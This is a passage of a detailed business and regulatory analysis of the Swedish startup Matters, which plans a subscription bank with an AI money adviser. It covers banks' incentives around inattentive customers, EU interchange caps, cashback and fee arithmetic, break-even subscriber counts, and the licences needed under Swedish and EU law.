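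Deposits don't have this limit, because a customer can't default on a deposit. One who leaves SEK 300,000 in an account without interest is worth more to the bank than one who leaves SEK 50,000. But someone who is really bad with money has no savings to leave there. The ideal depositor earns well, spends less than they earn and never looks at the interest rate. Most people would say that this person manages money quite well, apart from ignoring the interest rate.

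A more accurate version of Österström's remark would be that banks earn the most from customers who are solvent and inattentive. Banks therefore have some reason to help customers manage their money. They gain when a borrower avoids default and when a customer saves more, as long as the savings stay in a low-rate account. The budgets and savings goals in banks' apps fit this pattern.

### Hidden charges and the trouble with honesty

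In the 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson showed why an honest bank can fail to win a rival's customers by telling them that the rival profits from their inattention. This can happen even when many firms compete and advertising is free. Their main example is a bank account with a hidden fee for letting the balance fall too low.

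The model has two kinds of customers. Careful ones think about hidden fees when they choose a bank, and assume the worst if they can't see them. Careless ones compare only the visible price of the account. Events then happen in this order:

1. Each bank sets a price for the account and a price for the extra fee, and decides whether to hide the fee.
2. Customers choose a bank. Careful customers can also take some trouble to avoid the fee, for example by keeping more money in the account.
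3. Everyone who didn't take that trouble pays the fee.

Suppose the highest fee a bank can charge is SEK 1,000 a year, avoiding it takes effort worth SEK 200, and 60 percent of customers are careless enough to pay it if it is hidden. Running the account costs nothing. A bank that hides the fee expects to collect SEK 600 per customer. Competition forces it to spend that money attracting customers, so it offers everyone a welcome gift worth SEK 600. An honest bank charges nothing and offers no gift.

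| Customer | At the bank with the hidden fee | At the honest bank |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Gets 600 and pays 1,000, so loses 400 | 0 |
| Careful | Gets 600 and spends 200 worth of trouble, so gains 400 | 0 |

The careless customer would be better off at the honest bank but sees only that the other bank offers a SEK 600 gift. If the honest bank advertises to explain the trick, careless customers who understand it become careful. They are then better off taking the other bank's gift and avoiding its fee, so the honest bank pays for the advertising and gains no customers.

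The bank with the hidden fee has no reason to explain it either, because it earns SEK 400 from a careless customer but loses SEK 600 on the same customer once they learn to avoid the fee. Careless customers pay for the gifts that careful ones receive, and no bank profits from teaching the careless to avoid the fee. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

Let α be the share of careless customers, F the highest possible fee and e the cost of avoiding it. With full competition the gift is worth αF, so a careful customer at the bank with the hidden fee gains αF − e, which is positive whenever α is greater than e/F. In the example, e/F is 20 percent and α is 60 percent, so careful customers prefer the bank with the hidden fee. If only 10 percent of customers were careless, the gift would shrink to SEK 100, less than the cost of avoiding the fee, and careful customers would prefer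 the honest bank.

Customers do learn over time. Gabaix and Laibson cite research showing that American bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they stay with their bank. But new careless customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and banks invent new fees.

### Does the model fit Swedish banks?

Zero interest on a payment account works much like a hidden fee if customers don't think about the rate when they choose a bank, even though anyone can look it up.

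Some of what banks gain from low deposit rates may go toward cheaper mortgages. After 2022, both deposit rates and variable mortgage rates rose less than market rates. Finansinspektionen wrote that this could be seen as partly protecting households with mortgages at the expense of households with savings. By September 2025, the gap between the average variable mortgage rate and Stibor had shrunk by 0.2 percentage points since the rate increases began. Like the careful customer in the model, a household with a large mortgage and savings at another bank gets the cheaper mortgage without paying for it through a low deposit rate.

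In the year to mid-2023, Swedish banks' interest income rose by SEK 353 billion and their interest costs by SEK 233 billion. In a fully competitive market, most of the extra SEK 120 billion would have gone back to customers, but the banks kept a good deal of it. An honest rival therefore has more room to compete than the model with full competition implies.

The model still predicts trouble for Matters. Its adviser may teach a customer to move SEK 100,000 from a payment account to a savings account with a decent rate, which may earn the customer hundreds of kronor more a year. The customer can then go back to an ordinary bank, keep the savings account and stop paying Matters.

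Matters could escape this if avoiding mistakes takes continuous work and the adviser does that work. If avoiding the hidden fee in the example took SEK 700 worth of trouble instead of SEK 200, careful customers would lose SEK 100 at the bank with the hidden fee and would choose the honest one. Moving savings once is easy, but people might pay someone to do the tedious work of checking rates every month, keeping just enough in the payment account and noticing when a subscription goes up in price. Customers could more easily do without an adviser that only gives tips than one that can move the money itself.

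The model may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a careless customer who understands the problem behaves perfectly from then on. Many people know that their savings earn nothing and still don't move them. They might pay for help because they know they won't do it themselves. On the other hand, ChatGPT and similar assistants can reduce the work of avoiding mistakes at an ordinary bank, which lowers e for everyone and shrinks Matters' advantage.

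New banks also have more reason to be generous than old ones. In the model by Egan and colleagues, a bank with few customers gains more by offering good terms because it has few existing customers to exploit. This fits Sweden, where the big banks pay some of the lowest rates. But attracting customers is expensive. The researchers estimate that it costs an American bank about 15 cents to bring in one extra dollar of deposits from new customers. And if a generous new bank succeeds, it will eventually have many sleepy customers too, and less reason to stay generous.

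### Customers who pay and never show up

Even if Matters keeps no deposit margin, it may not want to help customers manage their money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the most from customers who pay and never use the service. If the fee were SEK 100 a month, and computing and support cost SEK 40 for an active user and SEK 5 for an inactive one, Matters would earn SEK 60 a month from the active user and SEK 95 from the inactive one.

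Gyms have long had this business model. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 averaged 4.3 visits a month and paid over $17 per visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 per visit. On average, they could have saved $600 over their membership.

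Gym members with a monthly contract could cancel at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay for more than a year than members who had signed up for a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about how much they would exercise and how soon they would cancel if they stopped.

Someone who signs up for a bank with an AI adviser may make the same mistake. They plan to set a budget, ask for advice every week and save more. After a month they stop opening the chat but keep paying the fee. Matters says it wants to help inattentive people, who are also the most likely to forget about the fee.

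The comparison with gyms has limits. A gym can't exercise for its members, whereas an adviser could in principle move savings while the customer does nothing. Customers who never talk to the adviser also still get something for their money, because they use the bank account every day. And a flat fee limits the cost of inattention, whereas the cost of a deposit margin grows with the balance. A margin of 1.5 percentage points costs someone SEK 4,500 a year on SEK 300,000, but only SEK 300 on SEK 20,000. A forgotten subscription would therefore probably cost less than the margin for people with large idle balances, but could easily cost more for people with small ones.

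Matters could reduce the problem by pausing the fee for customers who get no benefit, or by charging according to how much they save. Dina reports no such terms. Any decent money adviser should point out subscriptions that a customer pays for but doesn't use. Some customers will pay for Matters without using it, so once the adviser is available, a simple test will be whether it tells them.

### How much of the argument holds

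Banks earn money from behaviour that customers could avoid, and in Sweden the best evidence is the low interest on savings. Banks earn more when customers leave savings idle. They also earn more when customers manage loans badly, but only until default becomes likely. Banks with many passive depositors have little reason to tell them about better savings rates, though they do have reasons to prevent defaults and encourage saving.

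The argument is weakest when applied to Matters. A flat fee would let Matters give advice that would cost a big bank money, such as to move savings elsewhere. Whether it gives that advice will depend on what it earns from deposits, whether the adviser can act, and how it treats customers who stop using it.

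## The flat fee and the returned card and currency charges

Matters has not published a price, so the examples below assume a fee of SEK 49 a month, or SEK 588 a year. They also assume that Matters returns everything it receives from card charges and currency markup. Dina reports that these fees will go back to customers but gives no percentages.

### Where a shop's card charge goes

A shop pays a small charge each time a customer pays by card. *Regulation (EU) 2015/751* (2015), the European Union law that limits part of this charge, describes the usual arrangement. The issuing bank gives the customer the card, and the acquiring bank handles card payments for the shop. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets the rules.

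Suppose a customer spends SEK 500 by debit card and the shop's total charge is SEK 2.50. That total is an assumption, since shops negotiate different deals. The payment then works like this:

1. The issuing bank approves the purchase and takes SEK 500 from the customer's account.
2. It keeps the interchange, at most SEK 1, and passes on SEK 499.
3. The acquiring bank pays the network about SEK 0.40.
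4. The acquiring bank pays the shop SEK 497.50 and keeps the remaining SEK 1.10 or so for its own costs and profit.

Swedbank Pay's *Card Scheme Fee Rates effective 1st of July 2026* (2026) lists the fees that make up the network's share. For an ordinary Mastercard purchase in a Swedish shop, they add up to roughly 0.04 percent plus one or two euro cents.

Matters could return only the issuing bank's share, SEK 1 of the SEK 2.50. If a licensed partner issued the card, the partner would receive that krona first and might keep some of it.

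### The EU caps

EU law caps interchange on consumer cards at 0.2 percent of the purchase for debit cards and 0.3 percent for credit cards. Both caps are still in force. In May, the retailers' association EuroCommerce cited the same rates in *Merchants call on EU institutions to cap commercial cards interchange* (2026). The European Commission reviewed the caps in 2020 and saw no need for new legislation at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Regulation capping interchange fees fulfils its objectives, according to Commission*.

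Actual rates can be lower. Member states may set a lower cap for domestic purchases. *Interchange and Scheme Fees*, published by the payment company myPOS, lists domestic Visa debit rates from 0.10 to 0.20 percent. At 0.10 percent, Matters would have half as much to give back as at 0.20 percent.

A consumer bank has few ways to earn more from interchange. Under the regulation, bonuses that a network pays an issuing bank count as interchange, so Visa or Mastercard can't make up the difference with a side payment. Prepaid cards fall under the debit cap, so starting with one instead of a bank account wouldn't help either. Business cards are exempt and bring in 1.3 to 2.4 percent, according to EuroCommerce, but people may use them only for business expenses. The caps also don't cover purchases where the shop's payment provider is outside the EU, so Matters could earn more per krona when a customer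 spends in New York than in Berlin.

Companies such as American Express can also be exempt from the caps, because they both issue the card and handle the shop's side of the payment. The exemption gives them more room to fund rewards. Klarna launched a benefits programme for European customers in August to compete with American Express (Karlgren, 2026, *Klarna kopierar och utmanar American Express*). A company whose cards fall under the caps has to pay for most such perks from sources other than interchange, such as membership fees or deals with shops.

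The caps cost card issuers more than $3 billion a year, according to Digital Transactions' *European Commission Report Details Wealth Redistribution From Interchange Regulation*. CMS's *EC* (2020) notes that shops didn't get the full benefit because network fees and acquiring banks' margins rose afterwards. Another network fee increase was due in October 2026, when Visa's service fee for purchases in Swedish shops was to go from 0.035 to 0.045 percent. None of this fee goes to the issuing bank, so Matters can't use it to fund cashback.

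### Why American cashback is bigger

American banks receive far more from each card purchase. Debit interchange averaged 0.73 percent of the purchase in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network*. Large banks can receive at most 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, and one more cent if they qualify for the fraud-prevention adjustment. On a $50 purchase, that is up to 24.5 cents, compared with 10 cents under the EU rules. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets are exempt from the cap, and the average on exempt purchases was 1.21 percent, six times the EU cap.

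Jiko, an American startup with a plan similar to Matters', planned to charge $9 a month, or $100 a year, for an account with 1 percent cashback on a Discover debit card (Fortune, 2020). A customer paying monthly would have earned back the fee by spending $900 a month. With cashback of 0.2 percent, the EU's cap on debit interchange, the customer would have had to spend $4,500 a month. Discover's debit interchange averaged 1.22 percent in 2024, so a card like Jiko's could return 1 percent and still leave a little for the companies behind it.

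Credit card rewards in the United States can be even larger. The country has no general cap on credit card interchange, and Agarwal and colleagues found that interest from customers who carry debt also helps pay for rewards. That interest income may shrink. In November 2026, the White House signalled that it would work with the incoming Congress on a 10 percent limit on credit card interest, according to PYMNTS's *How a 10% Credit Card Rate Cap Could Change Rewards Funding* (2026).

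### What a customer would get back

A customer who spends SEK 12,000 a month by debit card generates at most SEK 24 in interchange. Returning all of it would reduce the cost of a SEK 49 account to SEK 25 a month. The table shows the result for other amounts, in SEK.

| Monthly card spending | Interchange returned | Fee minus interchange |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 12 | 37 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 25 |
| 24,500 | 49 | 0 |
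| 40,000 | 80 | −31 |

Interchange covers the whole fee only for a customer who spends at least SEK 24,500 a month by card. Sambla's typical customer has a monthly income of SEK 35,000–40,000, and few people on that income would have that much left for card purchases after tax and housing. At a fee of SEK 99, the break-even point would be SEK 49,500.

The flat fee is also hardest on people who spend little. The customer at the top of the table pays SEK 37 a month for the account, while the one at the bottom comes out SEK 31 ahead. This fits poorly with Österström's goal of financial wellbeing for anyone, unless Matters charges people on low incomes less.

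Returned currency fees can make the offer look much better. Suppose the customer who spends SEK 12,000 a month spends SEK 20,000 of the yearly total in other currencies. A 2 percent markup on that is SEK 400 a year, or about SEK 33 a month. The customer then gets back SEK 57 a month, including SEK 24 of interchange, on a SEK 49 account and seems to gain SEK 8.

But the SEK 33 is the customer's own money, because the customer pays the currency markup, whereas the shop pays interchange, at least directly. Returning the markup leaves the customer where they would have been with a bank that used the market rate, except that the Matters account still costs SEK 25 a month. The customer does save SEK 400 a year compared with a bank that keeps the 2 percent, which is a real benefit for people who travel or shop abroad.

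Matters could convert money at the market rate instead of charging a markup and paying it back later. That would be easier to understand, and customers wouldn't have to wait for their money. It would also make the cashback total look smaller, which may be why a company would prefer the more complicated version.

### What other banks charge

Sweden's big banks commonly charge for a card or for a package with an account, a card and an app, usually no more than a few hundred kronor a year. A Matters account would cost SEK 300 a year, which is the SEK 588 fee minus SEK 288 of returned interchange. That is close to what many people already pay, so price alone gives them little reason to switch or to stay away.

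Matters compares less well with neobanks. Revolut offers a free basic account alongside its paid plans, and its customers earn points on their spending. Revolut's *Banking & Beyond* reports 1 million users in Sweden. For Matters to be a better deal than a free account, its adviser has to be worth at least SEK 300 a year to our customer.

It could be, since one percentage point more interest on SEK 50,000 is SEK 500 a year. But a customer with SEK 10,000 in savings would gain only SEK 100 and need the adviser to find the other SEK 200 elsewhere, perhaps in a forgotten subscription.

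### Does the cashback encourage spending?

Matters wants its adviser to help people spend more carefully, but they get more cashback when they spend more.

The incentive to spend more is very weak, though. At 0.2 percent, an extra SEK 1,000 of spending earns the customer SEK 2. If the adviser persuaded someone to cut their card spending from SEK 12,000 to SEK 10,800 a month, they would lose SEK 2.40 in cashback and keep SEK 1,200.

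People don't always stop to think about the amount returned, and a cheerful notification after each purchase could influence them more than the money itself. The currency refund is a bigger concern because it comes to SEK 20 per SEK 1,000 and could feel like a reward for shopping abroad. Agarwal and colleagues found extra spending among Americans with reward cards, but those cards offered larger rewards and let people borrow, so the finding is weak evidence about a debit card that returns 0.2 percent.

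Matters may even save a little money each time a customer decides not to buy something. An ordinary bank keeps the SEK 2 per SEK 1,000 spent, but Matters would return it and still have to process the payment. Large American card issuers spent an average of 4.1 cents processing each debit payment in 2023, before fraud losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. That is about SEK 0.39 at an assumed SEK 9.5 to the dollar. At that rate, a customer who makes 40 purchases a month would cost Matters about SEK 16, though a startup without the large banks' volumes would probably pay more.

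If Matters wants to remove the tension altogether, it could reward saving instead. The American startup HMBradley based customers' interest rate on the share of their income they saved each month, according to Finextra's *Max Levchin backs digital banking startup built to reward savers*. Matters could pay the same SEK 24 to customers who had saved a set amount that month. But people with high incomes find it easier to save a large share of what they earn, so a target based on each customer's own past saving might be fairer.

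### The interest Matters hasn't mentioned

Once Matters has given back card and currency charges, it could still add to the monthly fee with a deposit margin or lending.

The deposit margin could easily be worth more than the fee. The Riksbank raised its policy rate to 2 percent, effective 11 November 2026, according to Jordbruksaktuellt's *Styrräntan höjs till 2 procent*. A bank can earn close to that rate with little risk, so the idle SEK 50,000 from the earlier example would bring in about SEK 1,000 a year, compared with SEK 588 from the fee. The margin would equal the fee at a balance of SEK 29,400.

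| Item, for one customer | SEK a year |
|---|---|
| Fee at SEK 49 a month | 588 |
| Interchange on SEK 12,000 a month | 288 |
| Currency markup on SEK 20,000 a year | 400 |
| Interest at 2 percent on SEK 50,000 | 1,000 |

For this customer, the interest is worth more than the two charges Matters has promised to return combined. If Matters paid out all of the interest, the customer would have SEK 700 left after Sweden's 30 percent tax on it, enough to cover the fee without any cashback. If Matters kept it, the customer's lost interest would exceed the fee. It is therefore more useful to ask who gets the interest than how much cashback the account offers.

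Income from deposits is also less predictable than a subscription. Each change of 0.25 percentage points in the policy rate adds or removes SEK 125 a year on a SEK 50,000 balance. In November, the Riksbank thought another increase was likely in the coming year, though its governor, Erik Thedéen, saw a low probability of one before the end of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Thedéen* (2026). If rates fell to zero again, the margin would nearly disappear, but the SEK 49 fee would keep coming in. This is a good business reason for a flat fee, apart from any wish to treat customers better.

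Higher interest can also help to sell subscriptions. Revolut advertises returns of "up to 3,69%", a rate from May 2026 for a dollar fund offered to customers on its Ultra plan. The fund isn't comparable with a Swedish savings account, because customers' capital is at risk and changes in the exchange rate could wipe out the gain for someone who measures returns in kronor. But it shows that a company can make better returns part of what subscribers pay for.

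Lending would bring in much more. The SEK 100,000 loan in the earlier example earned the bank SEK 7,950 a year before costs and losses, as much as the fees from 13 or 14 subscribers. A company struggling to find subscribers would be under a lot of pressure to start lending to the ones it had. Whether Matters can lend or earn money on deposits depends on the licence it gets.

### How many subscribers would pay for the staff?

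The illustrative staff cost given earlier, $1.7 million a year, is about SEK 16 million at SEK 9.5 to the dollar. If the whole SEK 49 monthly fee went to salaries, about 27,000 subscribers would cover that cost.

The table also includes costs of SEK 16 a month for processing card payments and SEK 20 for AI computing and customer support. The SEK 20 is a guess, and could be much lower if most customers rarely used the adviser, or higher if they talked to it every day.

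| Assumptions | Left per subscriber each month (SEK) | Subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|
| SEK 49 fee, no costs per customer | 49 | 27,000 |
| Minus card processing | 33 | 40,000 |
| Minus card processing, AI and support | 13 | 103,000 |
| Same costs, but Matters keeps SEK 24 of interchange | 37 | 36,000 |
| Same costs, but the fee is SEK 99 | 63 | 21,000 |
| Same costs and a SEK 49 fee, but Matters keeps 2 percent on SEK 50,000 | 96 | 14,000 |

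Returning the interchange nearly triples the number of subscribers Matters needs, from 36,000 to 103,000. Keeping the interest on deposits cuts the number to 14,000. The last row assumes that customers leave SEK 50,000 in their accounts despite having an adviser.

These figures are too low for a real bank, which also has to pay for offices, audits, fraud losses and advertising, and meet capital requirements. It would also need more than 14 people to serve 100,000 customers. If Matters spent SEK 300 on advertising to attract each subscriber and had SEK 13 a month left from each after other costs, it would need about 23 months to earn the money back, and it would lose money on a customer who left after a year.

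If Matters raised its fee from SEK 49 to SEK 99, it would need only about a fifth as many subscribers, because the costs per customer stay the same. But the customer who spends SEK 12,000 a month would then pay SEK 75 a month after cashback, or SEK 900 a year, and would expect a much better adviser.

### bunq and Revolut

Some Europeans pay monthly for an app bank. The Dutch bank bunq began with paid accounts when many rivals offered free ones. It survived and grew, so it is the best evidence that a neobank can start by charging. It later added a free account, which suggests that the fee put off some people bunq wanted as customers.

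Bunq started out with paid accounts but became clearly profitable by depending on interest income, as other banks do. Mastercard's *bunq first bank in Europe to leverage AI in open banking* dates its "structural profitability" to the end of 2022. The European Central Bank had just raised its deposit rate from −0.5 to 2 percent in six months, so bunq now earned money on customers' deposits. In 2023, bunq's first full year of profit, its interest income grew much faster than its fee income. It had also moved into lending by buying Capitalflow, an Irish business lender.

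Revolut took the opposite route, starting with free accounts and adding paid plans later. Even with tens of millions of customers, it got only about 14 percent of its 2024 revenue from subscriptions, or £423 million of £3.1 billion, according to its annual report. Interest brought in £790 million, nearly twice as much.

Revolut's paid plans include insurance, better currency terms and subscriptions to other companies' services, while its ordinary banking is free. Matters would charge for ordinary banking and add an adviser. Jiko's founder compared its fee to Netflix or Amazon Prime, but Revolut offers a free alternative to a paid bank account, whereas Netflix's shows aren't available free from a competitor.

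Revolut had 52.5 million customers at the end of 2024. If every subscriber had paid £7.99 a month, the British price of its Premium plan, its £423 million in subscription revenue would have come from about 4.4 million people, or roughly 8 percent of customers. The true share could be higher, because there is a cheaper plan, or lower, because some plans cost much more and business customers also pay. If 8 percent of Revolut's million Swedish users subscribed, it would have about 80,000 paying customers in Sweden. At SEK 49 a month, with all the interchange returned and no income from deposits, Matters would need more paying customers than that to cover the pay of its current staff.

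## What Matters must be authorised to do

The licences Matters needs depend on what it wants to do, because Swedish and EU law tie each permission to an activity. A company that takes deposits needs millions of euros in capital, while one that only reads customers' bank statements needs very little.

Most of these applications go to Finansinspektionen, which reviews a firm's capital, business plan, owners and management, according to its *Apply for authorisation*. The table lists the permission each activity usually requires.

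| Activity | Permission in Sweden | Minimum starting capital | Main protection for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accounts at other banks | Registration for account information services | None, but the firm needs liability insurance | The firm needs the customer's consent and may use the data only for the service |
| Issuing a card and holding payment balances | Licence as an e-money institution | €350,000 | The firm must keep customers' money apart from its own |
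| Taking deposits | Banking licence | €5 million | The state deposit guarantee |
| Lending to consumers | Licence as a bank or credit market company | €5 million | Credit checks, limits on cost and a right to withdraw |
| Giving investment advice | Licence under the Securities Market Act | €75,000 if the firm holds no customer assets | The advice must suit the customer |

These are minimums. A firm that grows has to hold more capital.

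### Reading accounts, moving money and issuing cards

EU payment law requires banks to give registered firms access to a customer's payment accounts if the customer agrees. Using this access would be the cheapest way for Matters to launch its adviser. Someone with a salary account at Swedbank could connect it and ask the adviser what they spent money on last month.

The law covers only payment accounts. The adviser might have data showing that a customer pays a mortgage lender SEK 6,000 a month but not the interest rate, and it might have no data on savings accounts or funds. The open-data plans that Nolan thinks Europe is abandoning would have filled some of these gaps.

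Moving money out of an account at another bank requires a further permission, for payment initiation, which requires at least €50,000 in capital. Matters could then prepare a transfer from the customer's old bank to a better savings account, and the customer would approve it.

If Matters wants to issue its own card and hold balances, it will probably need to become an e-money institution. The capital requirement is modest, but the regulator's application form (Finansinspektionen, 2018) requires extensive paperwork, including instructions on risk management, a general risk assessment and internal routines against money laundering. The 14-person company would need people who can write these documents and follow them.

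An e-money institution has to keep customers' money in a separate bank account or in safe, easily sold assets. If the institution fails, customers should get their money back, though this can take time. The deposit guarantee does not pay out in that case.

EU law also forbids e-money institutions from paying interest on balances, but they can generally keep what they earn on the customer money they set aside. At a policy rate of 2 percent, Matters could earn up to SEK 1,000 a year on a balance of SEK 50,000, while the customer would earn nothing. An adviser loyal to customers would therefore tell them to keep as little as possible in their Matters account. Matters could use the income to lower the monthly fee for everyone, but it couldn't pay each customer the interest on their own balance.

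Sweden has an even lighter option for small payment firms, which can register instead of getting a full licence if they handle no more than €3 million in payments a month on average. At about SEK 11 to the euro and monthly card spending of SEK 12,000 per customer, that limit allows about 2,750 customers. That would be enough for a test, but the registration isn't valid in other countries.

### The new EU payment rules

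The EU is about to replace this system. The third Payment Services Directive (PSD3) will cover the licensing and supervision of payment firms, and the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will cover how they treat customers. Together they will merge the rules for payment firms and e-money institutions.

Neither was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed texts on 5 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted both on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, as Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Parliament still has to vote a second time. The committee's chair has said she would recommend accepting the Council's text without changes, so Parliament looks unlikely to reject or amend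 it.

The rules enter into force twenty days after publication in the EU's official journal, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Most apply 21 months later, and existing e-money institutions get up to 27 months to adapt, according to PwC Legal. If the EU published the rules in February 2027, most would apply from around December 2028.

Matters can therefore apply for an e-money licence under the current law, but it would have to show a few years later that it meets the new one. The extra capital is unlikely to be a problem, since the European Commission originally proposed raising the minimum for e-money services from €350,000 to €400,000.

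### Deposits and the guarantee

A company needs a banking licence to offer ordinary accounts where people keep their savings. Finansinspektionen's *Banking or financing business* describes banking as handling payments through general payment systems and receiving money that customers can get back within 30 days. The application costs SEK 1.5 million. The regulator decides within six months of receiving both the complete application and the fee.

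Customers of a Swedish bank get the state deposit guarantee. EU law sets the cover at €100,000 per person per bank, which Sweden converts into a fixed krona amount, currently a little over SEK 1 million. If a bank fails, customers normally get their covered deposits back within seven working days. Cover is temporarily higher after certain events, such as the sale of a home. The guarantee doesn't cover shares or funds.

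The limit applies to a customer's total deposits at each bank, even if the customer uses different apps. If Matters placed deposits with a partner bank where a customer already had SEK 900,000, the two balances would count together towards the limit. Matters would need to explain this clearly, because the customer might think the accounts were at different banks.

### Loans

Lending to consumers now requires almost the same licence as taking deposits. The separate licence for consumer credit firms no longer exists, so a consumer lender has to become a bank or a credit market company, which can also finance itself with money from the public.

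Borrowers have different protections than depositors do. The lender has to check that they can afford the loan, and they can usually withdraw from the agreement within 14 days. Sweden also caps interest and total cost. No guarantee scheme covers the loan, because the borrower owes the company money.

A lending licence would also increase the pressure on Matters to lend, since the company would already have paid for the capital and the compliance staff.

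### Can Matters afford a banking licence?

The €5 million that Sambla Group gives for a Swedish credit institution is also the general minimum for starting capital in EU law. Matters raised $5 million, or about €4.3 million, so it would have been around €700,000 short on the day it announced the round.

The gap grows as Matters spends. At the staff costs estimated earlier, $1.7 million (almost €1.5 million) a year, Matters would have about €1.4 million left after two years, or just over €1.2 million once it had paid the application fee. It would then need another €3.8 million to reach the minimum.

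A bank keeps this capital, which is its owners' money, and can hold it in safe assets while it operates. But EU rules don't allow a bank's capital to fall below the amount it needed to start, so the bank can't use the €5 million to cover its losses. If Matters lost another €1.5 million in its first year as a bank, it would have to raise about €5.2 million in total after the current round. Advertising, more staff and any lending would add to this.

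Matters could also apply outside Sweden. EU law lets countries accept as little as €1 million in starting capital for particular types of bank, and Lithuania has offered a specialised banking licence at that level. Matters already has enough money for that, but it would still have to show the authorities that it could cover its planned losses, and it would have to build a real organisation in Lithuania. The European Central Bank would make the final decision, because Lithuania, unlike Sweden, belongs to the EU's joint supervision system, in which the ECB licenses banks (ECB, 2019).

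### Four ways to get there

Matters could raise more money and apply for a Swedish banking licence directly. Such a licence allowed Northmill, a Stockholm fintech company, to launch savings accounts, payment services and cards (Northmill, 2019). Northmill got it two years after applying, according to Retail Banker International's *Swedish fintech Northmill secures banking licence*. The whole process can therefore take much longer than the six months the regulator promises, at least for a company whose first application is incomplete. If Matters applied in early 2027 and took as long as Northmill, it would become a bank in early 2029.

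Matters could start with a lighter licence. Revolut launched in 2015 with prepaid cards and currency exchange, and got a specialised banking licence in Lithuania in December 2018. By then it had millions of customers, which made it much easier to raise money. Starting this way would let Matters find out whether anyone will pay the monthly fee before it locks up €5 million.

Qred, which lends to small businesses, took longer to become a bank. It was eight years old when it got its Swedish licence in 2023, going by the founding year in FinTech Futures' *Swedish fintech Qred lands full banking licence* and the date of IBS Intelligence's *AI powered lender Qred wins banking license in Sweden* (2023). Qred said that deposits from savings accounts would cost it less than its other funding. Companies can no longer start lending to consumers in Sweden under a lighter licence and become banks later.

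Matters would be able to open sooner with a partner bank's licence than with its own. The German neobank N26 opened in early 2015 using Wirecard Bank's licence and got its own in July 2016. The partner holds the deposits, which its country's deposit guarantee covers, and is responsible to the regulator for the accounts. It also charges for this, and may keep part of the interchange that Matters has promised to customers. Solaris sells this kind of service, but Germany's regulator has to approve its new clients, so Matters could still end up waiting for a regulator.

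The last option is to buy a company that already has a licence. The British startup Tandem gave up its banking permission in 2017 after an investor withdrew. That August it agreed to buy Harrods Bank, a small bank owned by the London department store, and completed the purchase in January 2018. In the EU, the authorities normally have 60 working days to assess the buyer, and they can extend this if they need more information.

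Buying a bank would save Matters time but probably not money. The minimum capital for a bank is €5 million, and the owners would want to be paid for the bank's capital and its licence. Matters could pay in shares, if the sellers would accept shares in a company without a product. An e-money institution would be much cheaper, and the acquisitions Matters has mentioned could be of e-money institutions.

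Matters seems most likely to start with a partner or an e-money licence, because it wants to launch soon and can't yet afford to set up a bank. This is a guess based on the size of its funding round, as Matters has announced neither.

### Zinova

Zinova, another new Swedish company, is also starting with software. Tommy Jacobson launched it in spring 2026, and it aims to become a bank for small businesses. Andersen (2026) reports in *Småföretagare är fullständigt underbetjänade* that by September it had a few pilot customers on its analysis platform, and that accounts, cards and payments were to come later. She doesn't report whether Zinova has applied for a licence.

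Zinova has also hired someone with experience of a regulated company. Its chief executive, Mats Persson Bergius, used to run Marginalen, another Swedish bank. He calls Zinova AI-native. The company uses AI to develop its systems and plans to have AI agents handle customer cases.

But Zinova wants to use the time it saves for advice from humans. Persson Bergius says small business owners want to talk to "a real person, not a chatbot or a form". If he is right, and if consumers feel the same way about large decisions, an AI adviser may be easier to sell for groceries and subscriptions than for mortgages.

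Zinova's first product also gives an idea of what Matters could launch without a banking licence. A company needs permission for account information services to fetch data from customers' bank accounts, but not to analyse figures they upload themselves. Zinova can learn what customers want while it decides what to apply for, but it earns no interest or interchange in the meantime.

### Taking a licence to other countries

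A Swedish banking licence would let Matters operate across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) through a process called passporting. The bank tells Finansinspektionen which country it wants to enter and what it will offer, and Finansinspektionen informs the authority there. That country can't demand another licence. Norway, for example, accepts an equivalent licence from elsewhere in the area, according to Altinn's *License to operate as a bank*.

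Qred's chief executive, Emil Sunvisson, told Finextra that "markets that require a bank license are now unlocked". E-money institutions can passport too, but only for the services their licence covers, so Matters couldn't use an e-money licence to take deposits in Finland.

A passport removes the cost of a second licence, but probably not most of the cost of entering a second country. Finansinspektionen would still supervise the bank's capital, and the Swedish guarantee would cover deposits at its branches abroad, but local consumer law would apply. An adviser for Germany would have to know German tax rules and consumer credit law, and its German would have to be good enough for people to trust it with their savings.

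### When guidance becomes investment advice

Under EU law, investment advice is a personal recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular financial instrument, such as a share or a fund. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. Calling it "information" in the small print doesn't change this. It will be hard to claim that recommendations aren't personal when the adviser has read the customer's bank statements, so whether they count as investment advice will depend mostly on the type of product recommended.

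**"You can save 2,000 kronor more a month"** is budgeting guidance. It names no financial instrument, so it needs no investment licence. Matters needs permission to provide account information services if it bases the figure on accounts at other banks. Marketing law also applies, so Matters shouldn't advertise savings that few customers can achieve.

**"Repay the card before you save."** Suppose a customer owes SEK 20,000 on a credit card at 18 percent and has the same amount in a savings account at 2 percent. The debt costs SEK 3,600 a year and the savings earn SEK 400, so using the savings to repay the debt leaves the customer SEK 3,200 a year better off before tax. Recommending this isn't investment advice, since neither a card debt nor an ordinary savings account is a financial instrument. But if the SEK 20,000 is in a fund, the same advice in effect means telling the customer to sell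 the fund, which is probably investment advice and would then require a licence.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also has rules for personal recommendations about credit agreements. It isn't obvious whether advice to repay a loan early falls under them, so Matters would be wise to ask before it launches.

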